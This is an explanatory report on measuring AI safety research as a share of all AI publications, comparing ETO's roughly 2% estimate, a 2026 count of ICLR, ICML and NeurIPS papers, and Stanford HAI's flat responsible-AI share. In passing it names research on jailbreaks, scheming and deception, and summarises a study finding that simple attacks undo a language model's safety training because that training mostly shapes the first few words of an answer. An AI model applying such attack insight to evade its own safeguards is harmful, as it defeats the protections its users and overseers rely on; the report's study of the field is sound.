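# Safety and alignment papers as a share of all AI publications

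## How the safety share of AI research is calculated

The safety share of AI research is the number of AI safety papers divided by the number of all AI papers, with both counts taken from the same set of publications and the same period. AI safety research tries to keep AI systems from doing harm, whether through faulty behaviour, misuse or goals their makers never intended. Safety papers have multiplied since the late 2010s, but so have papers on the rest of AI. The share shows whether safety research has grown faster than the rest.

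Two estimates of safety's share of AI research seem to conflict. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), puts it at about 2% for 2018 to 2023 in *Still a drop in the bucket*. Researchers who classified every paper accepted at three leading machine learning conferences reported in 2026 that safety's share of those papers had risen from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3%.

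Calculating the safety share of AI research requires choosing a body of publications, a rule for which of them are AI papers, and a rule for which of the AI papers are safety papers. Changing any of these choices changes the percentage, even if the research itself stays the same. The two groups made all three choices differently and covered different years, so their percentages could both be right.

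### Where the papers come from

Many AI papers first appear on arXiv, a free online repository where researchers post preprints, which are papers shared before or without peer review. Moderators check that a submission is of interest to its field, a much lighter test than review by specialists. Counting depends heavily on the subject tags that researchers give their papers. Each paper gets one or more tags from a fixed list, such as "robotics" or "computer vision", and volunteer editors correct them.

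Peer review in machine learning happens largely at conferences. Conference papers are full publications, and acceptance at a big conference counts for about as much as acceptance at a top journal does in other sciences. The 2026 count covers the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). ICLR (2026) received 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 meeting, collected 76,139 reviews from 18,054 reviewers and accepted 5,355 papers (27.4%). According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compendium of AI statistics, NeurIPS drew about 26,400 people in 2025 and ICLR about 11,000, the two highest figures in its comparison, while ICML drew about 8,000.

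The safety share is easy to calculate for an AI conference, because every accepted paper can be counted as an AI paper. But conferences publish only part of AI research. For 2024, Stanford HAI counts about 62,000 AI papers at conferences of every kind, 124,000 in journals and 62,500 in repositories such as arXiv. A conference's share also depends on what researchers submit and what reviewers accept.

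Merged databases aim to cover journals, conference proceedings and preprints together. OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, collects records from sources including arXiv, the medical index PubMed and Crossref, an agency that registers publications, according to OpenAlex's *How it's built*. ETO's Merged Academic Corpus combines OpenAlex with arXiv itself and three other sources. It contains over 280 million articles, according to ETO's *Documentation* for the corpus.

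A publication database can list the same paper several times, as a preprint, as a conference paper and under several catalogues. ETO's software therefore compares titles, abstracts, reference lists and DOIs (the permanent identifiers that publishers assign to articles). It treats two records as the same paper if at least two of these match, or if one matches along with the year or the authors' surnames. It also runs a separate test for near-identical text. ETO dates the merged record by the earliest year listed, so a paper posted on arXiv in autumn 2025 and presented at ICLR in 2026 counts towards 2025 in ETO's data and 2026 in the conference count.

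*Identifying AI Research* (Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham, 2023) compared three collections: 88,305 papers from 13 top AI conferences since 2010, about 1.45 million papers from arXiv, and 72.6 million from CSET's merged corpus. The CSET figure excludes publications from before 2010 and those without a citation link to another publication. The merged corpus has kept its name, but in 2023 it drew on the China National Knowledge Infrastructure and Web of Science, two large commercial databases that are not among its five current sources. Two editions of an ETO figure may therefore be based on somewhat different collections.

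### Deciding which papers are about AI

Most of those millions of papers have nothing to do with AI, and no catalogue has a universally accepted way of marking the ones that do. In *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*, Aiken, Dunham and colleagues (2024) attribute this to ordinary subject lists, which follow the traditional disciplines while AI cuts across them. Keyword lists also work badly. When the publisher Elsevier tried to build one, its team cut 800,000 candidate terms to 797, and the outside experts it consulted still could not agree on a common set.

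CSET bases its definition of AI research on the subject tags that authors and editors assign to arXiv papers. In *Identifying the Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Text*, Dunham, Melot and Murdick (2020) took 1,060,321 arXiv papers from 2010 to 2019 and counted a paper as AI if it carried any of six tags: artificial intelligence, computation and language, computer vision, machine learning, multiagent systems or robotics. About 107,000 papers did. They then trained a classifier, a program that sorts papers into categories, to predict from the title and abstract alone whether a paper would carry one of the six tags. After testing it on arXiv papers held back from the training, they ran it on millions of papers from other databases, which have no arXiv tags. The definition can change with the field as CSET retrains the classifier on newer papers.

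Precision and recall measure how well a classifier sorts papers. Precision is the fraction of the papers it puts in a category that belong there, and recall is the fraction of all the papers belonging there that it finds.

On the held-back arXiv papers, Dunham and colleagues measured 83% precision and 85% recall for the classifier. Their list of 100 keywords reached 76% precision but only 43% recall, so it missed more than half of the AI papers. By 2023, with a newer model and many more tagged papers for training, Schoeberl and colleagues had the classifier at 89% precision and 87% recall. At those rates, the wrongly included papers nearly offset the missed ones in a total, so the classifier labels about 98 papers as AI for every 100 that arXiv's tags mark as AI.

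That is good performance, but it was measured on arXiv papers, which the classifier was trained on. On a harder test, the classifier found 81% of papers from the top AI conferences, nearly all of which should count as AI, while keywords found 50%. The classifier missed a NeurIPS paper on optimal algorithms for distributed optimization, which is mathematics that machine learning researchers use, and the paper's title doesn't mention learning. Nobody can compute precision or recall for the whole merged corpus, because no one has labelled it. The main concern is medicine, which Dunham and colleagues left out when they extended their classifier beyond arXiv because the training data contained few medical papers. ETO now runs the current models on every article from 2010 onwards with an English title or abstract, and ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* attributes roughly 10% of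 English-language AI research to medical applications.

How much does the choice of rule matter? Schoeberl and colleagues ran four methods over the same 72.6 million papers:

| Method | AI papers found in the merged corpus | Share of top-conference papers recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 2.49 million | 50% |
| Fields of study (similarity to Wikipedia-based descriptions of each field) | 2.72 million | 44% |
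| Classifier trained on arXiv tags | 2.71 million | 81% |
| Citation clusters in which most papers look like AI | 1.73 million | 76% |

A hypothetical 50,000 safety papers selected by all four methods would make up 1.8% of the largest total and 2.9% of the smallest. Methods with similar totals can also select different papers. The totals from the fields-of-study method and the arXiv classifier differ by fewer than 10,000 papers, but only 56% of the papers selected by one are also selected by the other. Only 595,000 papers are selected by all four methods.

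Other organisations define AI papers differently. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) follows the rule of the OECD's AI observatory, which counts a computer vision paper only if OpenAlex has also tagged it as artificial intelligence or machine learning, whereas CSET's method requires only the computer vision tag. A narrower rule like the OECD's shrinks the denominator. It can also shrink the numerator, because a safety paper that doesn't qualify as an AI paper is usually excluded, as it is in ETO's count.

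A classifier can't learn to identify safety papers from repository tags, as it can for AI papers in general. The leading repositories have no single AI safety category, as ETO points out, and there is no authoritative journal of AI safety either. Researchers have to write a definition and apply it by hand or by machine, and much of the disagreement about the share starts with that definition.

### Growth and share

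Reports about safety research often give its growth, which is a different quantity from its share. The two are tied together by simple division. If the share is safety papers over all AI papers, then for any two years

**new share / old share = (1 + growth of safety papers) / (1 + growth of all AI papers)**

with growth written as a fraction, so that 50% is 0.5 and 200%, which is a tripling, is 2. The share rises only if safety papers grow by a larger percentage than AI papers as a whole.

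Suppose a database holds 50,000 AI papers from one year, and 1,000 of them (2%) are about safety. Five years later, the yearly number of safety papers has tripled to 3,000. If the total has also tripled, to 150,000, the ratio of safety growth to total growth is 3/3 = 1 and the share is still 2%. If the total has grown by only half, to 75,000, the ratio is 3/1.5 = 2 and the share has doubled to 4%. If the total has quadrupled, to 200,000, the share has fallen to 1.5%, even though the number of safety papers has tripled.

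ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reports rapid growth in AI safety research and a share of only 2%. These findings are consistent, but without the growth rate of all AI papers over the same years, a reader can't tell whether the share rose, fell or stayed the same.

The identity requires the same body of publications and the same rules at both dates, so dividing the conferences' 8.3% by ETO's 2% does not measure growth. If a classifier misses the same fraction of papers in both years, the misses cancel and the ratio is still right, but a change in accuracy between the two years can distort the ratio. Dunham and colleagues found that the keywords they drew up in 2019 worked best on papers from that year and steadily worse on older ones, because the field's vocabulary had changed. A count that misses more of the older AI papers exaggerates the growth of AI research, which hides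 some of any rise in safety's share. Their trained classifier also did better on recent years, mainly because its training data included more papers from those years.

Pooling several years can also hide a rise in the share. ETO's *Documentation* for the Research Almanac, the public dashboard behind the 2% figure, describes its numbers as drawn from a recent multi-year period. The result is a period average, calculated by dividing all safety papers from those years by all AI papers from those years. The following example shows the effect of pooling in an invented field where the share triples.

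| Year | All AI papers | Safety papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 500 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 60,000 | 900 | 1.5% |
| 3 | 70,000 | 1,400 | 2.0% |
| 4 | 80,000 | 2,000 | 2.5% |
| 5 | 90,000 | 2,700 | 3.0% |
| Years 1 to 5 pooled | 350,000 | 7,500 | 2.1% |

A field whose share stayed at 2.1% in all five years would have the same five-year average. Updating the window only partly corrects this, because the average still trails well behind the latest year. If year 6 brings 3,500 safety papers among 100,000, the share that year is 3.5%, but the average for years 2 to 6 is 2.6%. Rounding to a whole percentage can also hide a small change between editions. In the conference data, the share reaches 8.3% in the final year, but pooling all the years gives 4.2%.

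### How fast the total is growing

The safety share rises only when safety papers grow faster than AI research as a whole. Stanford HAI counts about 102,000 AI publications in 2013 and about 258,000 in 2024, an increase of roughly 153%, or close to 9% a year on average. Growth from 2023 to 2024 was slower, at 6.3%. For their share to rise, safety papers would have had to increase by more than roughly 153% between 2013 and 2024, and by more than 6.3% in the final year.

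Stanford HAI's figures cover English-language computer science publications in OpenAlex. It identifies the AI papers with a program that matches titles and abstracts to an inventory of 15,000 computer science topics. ETO's total is larger. ETO counts nearly 200,000 articles on AI and medicine from 2019 to 2024, roughly 10% of its total, which implies about 2 million AI articles over those six years. Stanford HAI's count would reach only about 1.5 million even if every year had matched 2024. Stanford HAI's growth rate gives a rough idea of how fast the denominator changes, but using it in the identity with ETO's growth in safety papers would mix two bodies of publications and two definitions of AI.

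## The estimate that safety is about two percent of AI research

The 2% figure is the share of English-language AI articles that ETO's software labels as safety research. ETO published it in April 2024 for 2017 to 2022, and in 2025 reported about the same share for 2018 to 2023. The yearly number of safety articles roughly quadrupled in both periods, and both times ETO called the field "a drop in the bucket" of AI research.

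The estimate's main strength is its coverage. Besides OpenAlex and arXiv, ETO's Merged Academic Corpus draws on the commercial database The Lens, the academic catalogue Semantic Scholar and Papers with Code, a free platform for machine learning articles. A safety paper can therefore count whether it appeared at NeurIPS, in a medical journal or only on arXiv. ETO believes the corpus holds the large majority of published research in English. The Research Almanac uses only articles with an English title or abstract.

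The estimate leaves out articles published only in Chinese. ETO attributes the gap to Chinese policies that have made publication data hard to obtain. The omission probably doesn't hide much safety research. According to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024), safety made up 5% of the 172,621 AI papers that American authors published between 2017 and 2021, but only 1% of China's. If papers written only in Chinese resemble those that Chinese authors publish in English, adding them would lower the worldwide estimate.

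The count also leaves out research that companies and armed forces never publish. Including it could raise or lower the share, because companies keep some of both their safety work and their other work private. ETO cannot tell how much of this research exists or how it would change the numbers.

### The 2024 and 2025 editions

In its first edition, ETO counted about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, with growth of 315% between those two years, and put safety at "only 2%" of AI research. A companion post, ETO's *The state of global AI research*, has the matching figures for the whole field and for three of its large branches:

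| Topic | Articles, 2017–2022 | Share of AI articles | Growth, 2017 to 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI | 1.2 million | 100% | 121% |
| Computer vision | 400,000 | 32% | 121% |
| Robotics | 185,000 | 15% | 54% |
| Natural language processing | 135,000 | 11% | 104% |
| AI safety | 30,000 | 2% | 315% |

For every safety article, researchers published about 13 on computer vision and six on robotics, even though robotics was the slowest-growing of these topics. The safety share is a little higher than 2%, since 30,000 safety articles out of 1.2 million AI articles is 2.5%. The counts and percentages for the other topics suggest that the unrounded total was closer to 1.24 million, which would make the share about 2.4%.

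Safety research roughly quadrupled from 2017 to 2022 but still made up only about 2% of AI research. ETO's explanation is that AI research as a whole is growing too. The whole field also started from a far larger base. If both yearly counts rose in a straight line over those years, safety would have gone from about 1,900 articles a year to about 8,100, and AI as a whole from about 125,000 to about 275,000. AI research would then have gained about 25 articles for every one that safety gained. Safety's share still rose, because safety research grew by 315% while the total grew by 121%. ETO's case is strongest on the field's size, since about 98 of every 100 AI articles were about something else.

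For the second edition, ETO counted about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023. Output grew 312% over that period, with an especially big jump in 2023. ETO again put the share at about 2%, but this is limited confirmation of the first estimate because both editions use the same corpus and share five of their six years.

The new count is also hard to reconcile with the old one. If 45,000 articles are 2% of the total, the total is about 2.25 million, nearly twice the first edition's 1.2 million. Even a share of 2.5% would imply 1.8 million. Replacing 2017 with 2023 in the period covered can't account for the extra 600,000 articles, because the field was publishing only about 275,000 a year in 2022. Either ETO's collection of AI articles grew much larger between the editions, or safety's share was closer to 3% than 2%.

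The figures on authorship suggest that the collection changed. ETO found American authors on 40% of safety articles in the first edition and authors from American organisations on 30% in the second. That works out at about 12,000 American articles in the first period and 13,500 in the second, so articles without a recorded American author would account for nearly all of the 15,000 added to the worldwide count. Adding one year of articles is unlikely to explain that by itself, though a change in how ETO assigns countries could also have contributed. Either way, it would be a mistake to treat the increase from 30,000 to 45,000 as pure growth in safety research.

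### Why a broad definition strengthens the case

ETO calls its definition of safety research "broad by design". It includes explainability, unwanted bias and robustness to bad input data as well as the alignment of AI systems with human intentions. The prominent clusters of safety research that ETO listed in 2024 included algorithmic fairness, gender bias and data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from). A reader who worries mainly about advanced AI escaping human control would exclude many of the articles ETO counts.

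Removing articles that don't meet a stricter definition of safety can only lower the share, because the number of AI articles stays at 1.2 million while the number of safety articles falls. If half of the 30,000 safety articles were removed, the share would be 1.25%. The broad figure is therefore an upper limit for anyone who uses a stricter definition, and an overly narrow search by ETO can't explain why it is low.

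The ceiling holds only for definitions that fit within ETO's. ETO normally leaves out research agendas and is less likely to count public policy research, even when it is about AI safety. Someone with a narrow definition might want to include both, but they would have to add many such papers to offset leaving out those on robustness, explainability and bias.

ETO's broad definition of safety research suggests that it was not seeking the lowest possible figure, since a narrower definition would have produced a lower one. Its motives might be questioned because a low figure helps anyone who argues that safety needs more money, and Semafor pointed out that ETO's parent, CSET, had received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy, a charity backed by Dustin Moskovitz, a major advocate of AI safety.

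### An earlier estimate from citation clusters

CSET had published an even lower estimate two years before ETO's first post. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, mainly wanted to find out where safety research was happening and who was doing it, and they gave a share only in their conclusion. They used CSET's Map of Science, which sorts papers into clusters according to the citations between them. They looked for clusters in three technical areas:

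- robustness, which concerns systems that usually work but fail in unfamiliar or hostile conditions
- interpretability, which concerns what happens inside a model
- reward learning, in which a system learns what its goal should be, often from people, instead of receiving a fixed objective

They began with keywords such as "adversarial example", "imitation learning" and "corrigibility", based on three published overviews of safety research. They kept the 42 clusters in which at least 5% of papers contained a keyword and at least half were AI papers. After reading 20 to 30 titles from each cluster, they cut the list to 13. They then read the titles and abstracts of a random sample from each remaining cluster and dropped every cluster in which less than 40% of the papers looked relevant to safety.

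The eight remaining clusters contained 15,197 papers: 6,154 on robustness, 5,004 on interpretability and 4,039 on reward learning. One cluster of 4,406 papers dealt almost entirely with adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. Toner and Acharya compared the total with all clusters in which more than half of the papers were about AI. There were nearly 2,000 of these, with over 1.9 million papers. The safety total was 0.8% of that, and they concluded that safety research "may make up less than 1 percent" of AI research.

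That estimate has errors in both directions. In samples from the eight clusters, about 60% to 96% of papers were relevant to safety, depending on the cluster. Applying each cluster's percentage leaves roughly 12,500 relevant papers, or 0.7% of the total. Toner and Acharya also had doubts about including reward learning, because much of that work seemed to aim at making robots more responsive to their users. Excluding it leaves five clusters and lowers the share to about 0.6%.

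Other errors make the estimate too low. A safety paper counted only if it was in one of the eight clusters, so a reward learning paper that used deep reinforcement learning could be missed because it was in a general cluster on that technique. The 1.9 million is also too large as a count of AI papers, since it includes every paper in any cluster where more than half the papers were about AI. Toner and Acharya checked for missed clusters by running some searches with Chinese translations of their keywords, and found none. They asked readers to treat the brief as exploratory rather than definitive.

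The figures of "less than 1%" in 2022 and "2%" in 2024 don't show that the share doubled, because they were measured differently. Toner and Acharya counted whole clusters in three technical areas, while ETO labels articles one by one under a definition that also covers bias and other subjects. ETO would have found a higher share even if both had studied the same years. Still, two quite different methods both found a very small share, which makes it less likely that the result comes from a quirk of ETO's software. The two findings aren't fully independent evidence, because both relied on versions of CSET's corpus.

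### How the figure spread

By May 2024 the estimate had appeared as a range in the journal *Science*. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* that "only an estimated 1-3% of AI publications are on safety". The 25 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the best-known researchers in deep learning. They cited the 2022 brief for the range, along with the Research Almanac's page on AI safety, which they had consulted on 12 February 2024, some weeks before ETO's first post.

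The *Science* paper doesn't explain how those sources lead to 1–3%. ETO's 2% is the middle of the range and the brief's "less than 1 percent" is just below it, so the range looks like ETO's figure plus or minus one percentage point. Ashwin Acharya, who co-wrote the brief, is also one of the *Science* paper's 25 authors. The paper contains no new count, though a reader who comes across it, the brief and the Almanac separately might take them for three estimates that agree.

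Bengio and colleagues used the range to argue that safety is neglected, because people are putting vast resources into making AI more powerful and far less into making it safe. They argued that the open problems in safety need dedicated research, since developers can't solve them just by training bigger models with more computing power. They therefore called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use.

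The one-third share of funding doesn't follow from the 1–3% share of papers, since a safety paper may cost more or less than an average AI paper. The argument rests only on the premise that safety gets little attention, so the exact percentage hardly matters. Even a publication share of 8% would be far below a third. ETO's broad definition also suits the argument, because the research that Bengio and colleagues want funded includes robustness, interpretability and bias reduction.

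News coverage began on 3 April 2024, when Semafor reported ETO's 2% figure as an exclusive. Two days later, DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024) repeated the figure in its headline but gave it as "less than 2%" in the summary underneath, which was wrong because ETO's own counts come to slightly more than 2%.

Researchers and reference sites were still using the older sources in 2025 and 2026. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites the 2022 brief for its method, listing it among the important papers on classifying AI research. The wiki page *Safety Research & Resources*, in a copy from January 2026, presents the 1–3% range as current, alongside developments from 2025. The page is weak evidence of what specialists believe, but it shows how readers can mistake an old percentage for a new one when its dates are missing. The Almanac behind the range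 almost certainly stopped at 2022, as ETO's first post did, while the data in ETO's second post run to the end of 2023. The 1–3% range therefore almost certainly leaves out the big jump that ETO found in 2023.

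## The finding that safety's share of conference papers has multiplied

In the 2026 conference count, which covers all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 onwards, safety's share rose from 0.3% to 8.3%. Most of that rise came after 2023, the last year in ETO's data.

The researchers had DeepSeek V4 Flash, a large language model, read the title and abstract of every paper and assign it to one of four classes. The safety class covers work on advanced AI and misalignment, where systems pursue goals their makers didn't intend. The other three cover truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The model labelled 2,328 papers as safety, 4.2% of the total.

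| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

From 2019 to 2023, years that ETO's data also cover, 215 of 22,661 conference papers were about safety. That is 0.9%, compared with ETO's 2%. One would expect a lower share, because the conference count uses a definition of safety that leaves out fairness and most explainability work.

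The conference count has advantages over ETO's pooled figure as a measure of change. The researchers included every accepted paper instead of a sample and report each year separately. They also applied the same instructions to all eight years, so the written definition stayed the same as safety became a more popular subject. They have published the instructions, the code and the model's reasoning for each paper, so anyone can check a label.

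These papers also had to get past reviewers who rejected most submissions. The researchers put the conferences' acceptance rates at 20% to 30% throughout, though ICLR (2025) reports slightly higher rates of 31% for 2024 and 32% for 2025. ICLR gave one of its three outstanding paper awards in 2025 to a safety study of why simple attacks can undo a language model's safety training. The study's explanation is that the training mostly affects the first few words of a model's answer.

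### How much of the growth was a gain in share

The conferences accepted 111 times as many safety papers in 2026 as in 2019. Part of that increase came from the growth of the conferences themselves, which accepted 4.4 times as many papers of all kinds. The rest is a 25-fold rise in safety's share:

**999 / 9 = (11,979 / 2,701) × (8.34% / 0.333%), or about 111 = 4.4 × 25**

If safety had only kept pace with the conferences, they would have accepted about 40 safety papers in 2026 instead of 999.

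The 25 is the least reliable number in the count, because it depends on nine papers from 2019. If the language model missed another nine that year, the true rise was about 12-fold. A later starting year avoids the problem, since the counts are larger:

| Starting year | Rise in safety papers by 2026 | Rise in all accepted papers | Rise in safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 111-fold | 4.4-fold | 25-fold |
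| 2022 | 21-fold | 2.4-fold | 8.7-fold |
| 2023 | 9.9-fold | 1.8-fold | 5.5-fold |
| 2024 | 2.7-fold | 1.3-fold | 2.0-fold |

The share has at least doubled from any of these starting points. Even if the data from before 2023 are too sparse to trust, the share rose from 1.5% to 8.3% in three years.

Safety's share of conference papers rose by 1.2 percentage points from 2019 to 2023 and by 6.8 points from 2023 to 2026. The sharpest change came in 2024, when the conferences accepted about a third more papers than the year before but nearly four times as many safety papers. The timing fits a turn towards the risks of language models, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and researchers submit conference papers months before the meeting, but the count can't show what caused the jump. Most of the growth in the count came from researchers outside dedicated safety organisations.

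The 2026 row lacks NeurIPS, which meets late in the year, but adding it probably won't undo the latest rise. Paper Copilot, a site that compiles conference statistics, lists 5,275 accepted papers for NeurIPS 2025. If NeurIPS accepts the same number in 2026, and only 6.1% of them are about safety, the average across all three conferences in 2025, the full-year share will be 7.7%. For the full-year share to fall back to 6.1%, NeurIPS would have to accept only about 50 safety papers, less than 1% of its total. That would be surprising, because the researchers found similar shares at all three conferences.

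The missing NeurIPS data also obscures how quickly ICLR and ICML grew. Without NeurIPS, the 2025 total is about 6,970 papers, so the other two conferences together grew by roughly 72% in a year. ICLR (2026) reports 1,653 more accepted papers than in 2025, and ICML's total roughly doubled. Safety's share rose despite this rapid growth in the number of papers.

### What the safety papers are about

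The language model also sorted the safety papers into 17 subfields. Six of them account for almost nine-tenths of the total.

| Subfield | What it deals with | Papers, 2019–2026 | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | What happens inside a model | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | Training models to act as people intend | 457 | 20% |
| Adversarial robustness | Withstanding inputs designed to make a model fail | 298 | 13% |
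| Red-teaming | Attacking a model to find its weaknesses | 286 | 12% |
| Safeguards | Preventing harmful use or output | 199 | 9% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising systems whose work people can't easily check | 164 | 7% |
| Eleven others | | 267 | 11% |

Some subjects that are prominent in discussions of advanced AI hardly appear. Control, which aims to keep an AI system from doing harm even if it is trying to, has nine papers in eight years. There are five on model organisms, which are models that researchers give a dangerous trait in order to study it, and 34 on scheming and deception. The counts exclude workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, where the researchers say much safety work appears, so the low numbers don't prove that nobody works on these subjects.

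The mix of subfields has changed along with safety's share. Adversarial robustness was the largest subfield from 2020 to 2022, though the conferences accepted only 105 safety papers of any kind in those three years. Interpretability overtook it in 2023. Tests for dangerous capabilities, work on scheming, and methods for monitoring AI systems grew from almost no papers. About 91% of all the safety papers date from 2024 or later, so the totals in the table mostly describe the last three years.

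The two largest subfields, interpretability and alignment training, are also the easiest to dispute as safety research, because a developer may want to understand a model or train it to follow instructions simply to make a better product. Without them, the number of safety papers falls from 2,328 to 1,214, or 2.2% of all papers the conferences accepted. This lowers the share a good deal but has less effect on the finding that the share rose. Even if only half of the safety papers from 2026 are counted, along with all of those from earlier years, the share rises from 0.3% in 2019 to 1.0% in 2022 and 4.2% in 2026.

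### Earlier counts and authors' own labels

The low starting point fits the findings of a study on a neighbouring subject, the ethics of AI. In *On Quantifying and Understanding the Role of Ethics in AI Research*, Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018) searched the titles of 110,108 papers from leading conferences and journals for words such as "accountability", "privacy", "moral" and "fooling". They removed unrelated matches by hand and dropped "control" from their list because roboticists often use it in another sense.

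At the AI and robotics conferences, ethics terms never had more than about 12 matches per thousand titles. The frequency was rising at AAAI and IJCAI, two general AI conferences, but showed no clear trend at ICML or at NeurIPS (then called NIPS). Abstracts were also searchable for AAAI and NIPS, and the peaks there were again low, at about ten matches per thousand papers for AAAI and four for NIPS. Terms for fashionable techniques such as deep learning had been spreading since the early 2010s, with no comparable increase in ethics terms.

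The AI Index (2021), an earlier edition of Stanford HAI's yearly report, used the same group's data. It reports that many more titles have contained ethics terms since 2015, but that the average number of matches per paper stayed low. ETO describes the same pattern for safety. However, the list of search words doesn't include "safety", "alignment" or "interpretability", so these results give little information about safety's exact share before 2019. They do make it plausible that such subjects got little attention at the leading conferences in the 2010s.

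Authors also classify their own papers, because conferences ask them to choose a subject area when they submit. In an unofficial tally of ICLR 2026 submissions, 1,512, or 7.7%, were under "Alignment, Fairness, Safety". This is close to the conference count's 8.3%, but partly by luck. The heading includes fairness papers, which the conference count excludes from safety, and the tally covers submissions, most of which ICLR rejected. Some safety papers may also be missing because their authors chose another heading, such as foundation models, which drew about 20% of submissions.

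These labels are even less useful for measuring a trend. One ICLR call for papers lists "societal considerations including fairness, safety, privacy" as an area, puts the interpretation of learned representations in a separate area, and has no area with "alignment" in its name. NeurIPS has placed safety under the social and economic aspects of machine learning, together with fairness, privacy and interpretability. Comparing the size of these areas across years or conferences would partly measure differences in the headings.

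A looser rule gives a much higher figure. PIRA Blog's *What ICLR 2026 Is Really About* (2026) puts 953 posters, or 17.6%, in a group for safety, alignment and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training). The conference count was only slightly higher for ICLR and ICML combined. A poster can belong to several groups, so a paper that is mainly about something else can still count. One person did the sorting, and it covers only one year, so it offers no evidence of growth.

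### Why Stanford's count shows a flat share

The most serious challenge comes from Stanford HAI, which has counted papers on "responsible AI" every year since 2019 at four general AI conferences (ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and AAAI) and two specialist meetings on the ethics and social effects of AI (FAccT and AIES). It uses keywords to find papers on four topics: privacy, fairness, transparency, and "security and safety". In its 2026 report, Stanford HAI says that responsible AI makes up about 8% of papers at each of the four general conferences, and that this proportion "has remained flat since 2019".

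| Year | Safety papers, conference count (three conferences) | Security and safety papers, Stanford HAI (six conferences) | All responsible AI papers, Stanford HAI (six conferences) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 162 | 329 |
| 2020 | 26 | 168 | 489 |
| 2021 | 31 | 215 | 644 |
| 2022 | 48 | 285 | 696 |
| 2023 | 101 | 276 | 992 |
| 2024 | 370 | 521 | 1,278 |
| 2025 | 744 | 641 | 1,521 |
| Rise, 2019 to 2025 | 83-fold | 4.0-fold | 4.6-fold |

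Accepted papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS increased 4.5-fold over the same six years, so responsible AI papers just about kept pace, and security and safety papers fell slightly behind. This comparison is rough because Stanford HAI's numbers include three conferences that the total leaves out. But it supports the claim that the share stayed flat, and it shows nothing close to a 25-fold gain.

The two series are close in 2025, at 744 and 641 papers. They differ mostly in 2019, for which Stanford HAI found 18 times as many papers as the conference count. Older work on adversarial examples probably explains much of that gap. Toner and Acharya found thousands of papers on the topic. Keywords for security would catch many of them, while a language model used to identify work on advanced AI and misalignment could reasonably classify them under reliability. If so, both counts could be right. Research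 on the dangers of advanced AI would have multiplied from almost nothing, while broader work on making AI secure and fair grew about as fast as the conferences.

Stanford HAI's keywords also seem to give unsteady results. In the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), responsible AI fell from 13.8% to 9.0% of NeurIPS papers between 2023 and 2024, but rose from 3.4% to 8.2% of ICML papers. At AAAI the share then dropped from about 13% to 8% in 2025. It's hard to believe that researchers' interests moved in opposite directions in a single year at conferences as similar as NeurIPS and ICML. "Flat" is a fair description of the long run, but the swings are large enough to hide a moderate rise or fall.

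Stanford HAI's keywords also seem to miss many papers. Applying its percentages for 2025 to the papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS gives about 950 on responsible AI, a category that includes privacy, fairness and explainability. The conference count found 744 on safety alone, even under its narrow definition. The language model may have counted too many papers, but keyword searches tend to miss some, as Dunham and colleagues found with theirs. If safety researchers have adopted new terms faster than Stanford HAI has added them to its list, its count will understate the recent growth.

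Even so, Stanford HAI's figures show safety's share rising after 2023. Its security and safety papers increased 2.3-fold from 2023 to 2025, while the three conferences' accepted papers increased 1.9-fold. All of that gain in share came in 2024, the year of the sharpest jump in the conference count, and in 2025 safety papers grew more slowly than the conferences did. From 2019 to 2023, safety's share fell in Stanford HAI's figures but rose in the other source, since Stanford HAI's security and safety papers increased 1.7-fold while the conferences grew 2.5-fold. The evidence for a large gain in share is therefore much stronger for the period since 2023 than for the period since 2019, and the size of the gain depends heavily on whether the older robustness papers count as safety.

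## The view that paper counts say little about safety work

Both estimates treat published papers as a fair sample of safety work and give every paper equal weight. Critics, including some of the people who count the papers, dispute these assumptions.

### Safety work that never becomes a paper

AI companies do a lot of safety work that never appears in a journal or at a conference. They test models before release, block harmful requests and investigate incidents. They describe some of this in blog posts or system cards, which are reports on a new model's abilities and risks. Even *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, which gathered research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's own websites, left out system cards. It also found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex, one of ETO's main sources, though ETO can still find papers that Anthropic posts on arXiv.

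Semafor, reporting on ETO's findings in 2024, said technology companies would argue that safety is built into their work. OpenAI wasn't a major contributor in ETO's data, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that more and more of the company was thinking about safety all the time.

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) gives several reasons for companies to keep safety research private. A method that makes a model safer may also make it more capable, which would help competitors. A description of a defence may help an attacker. Some researchers may not want to spend time writing a paper. Secrecy also varies by subject. Delaney and colleagues consider interpretability fairly harmless to publish, but some work on robustness could teach adversaries how to get past a safeguard.

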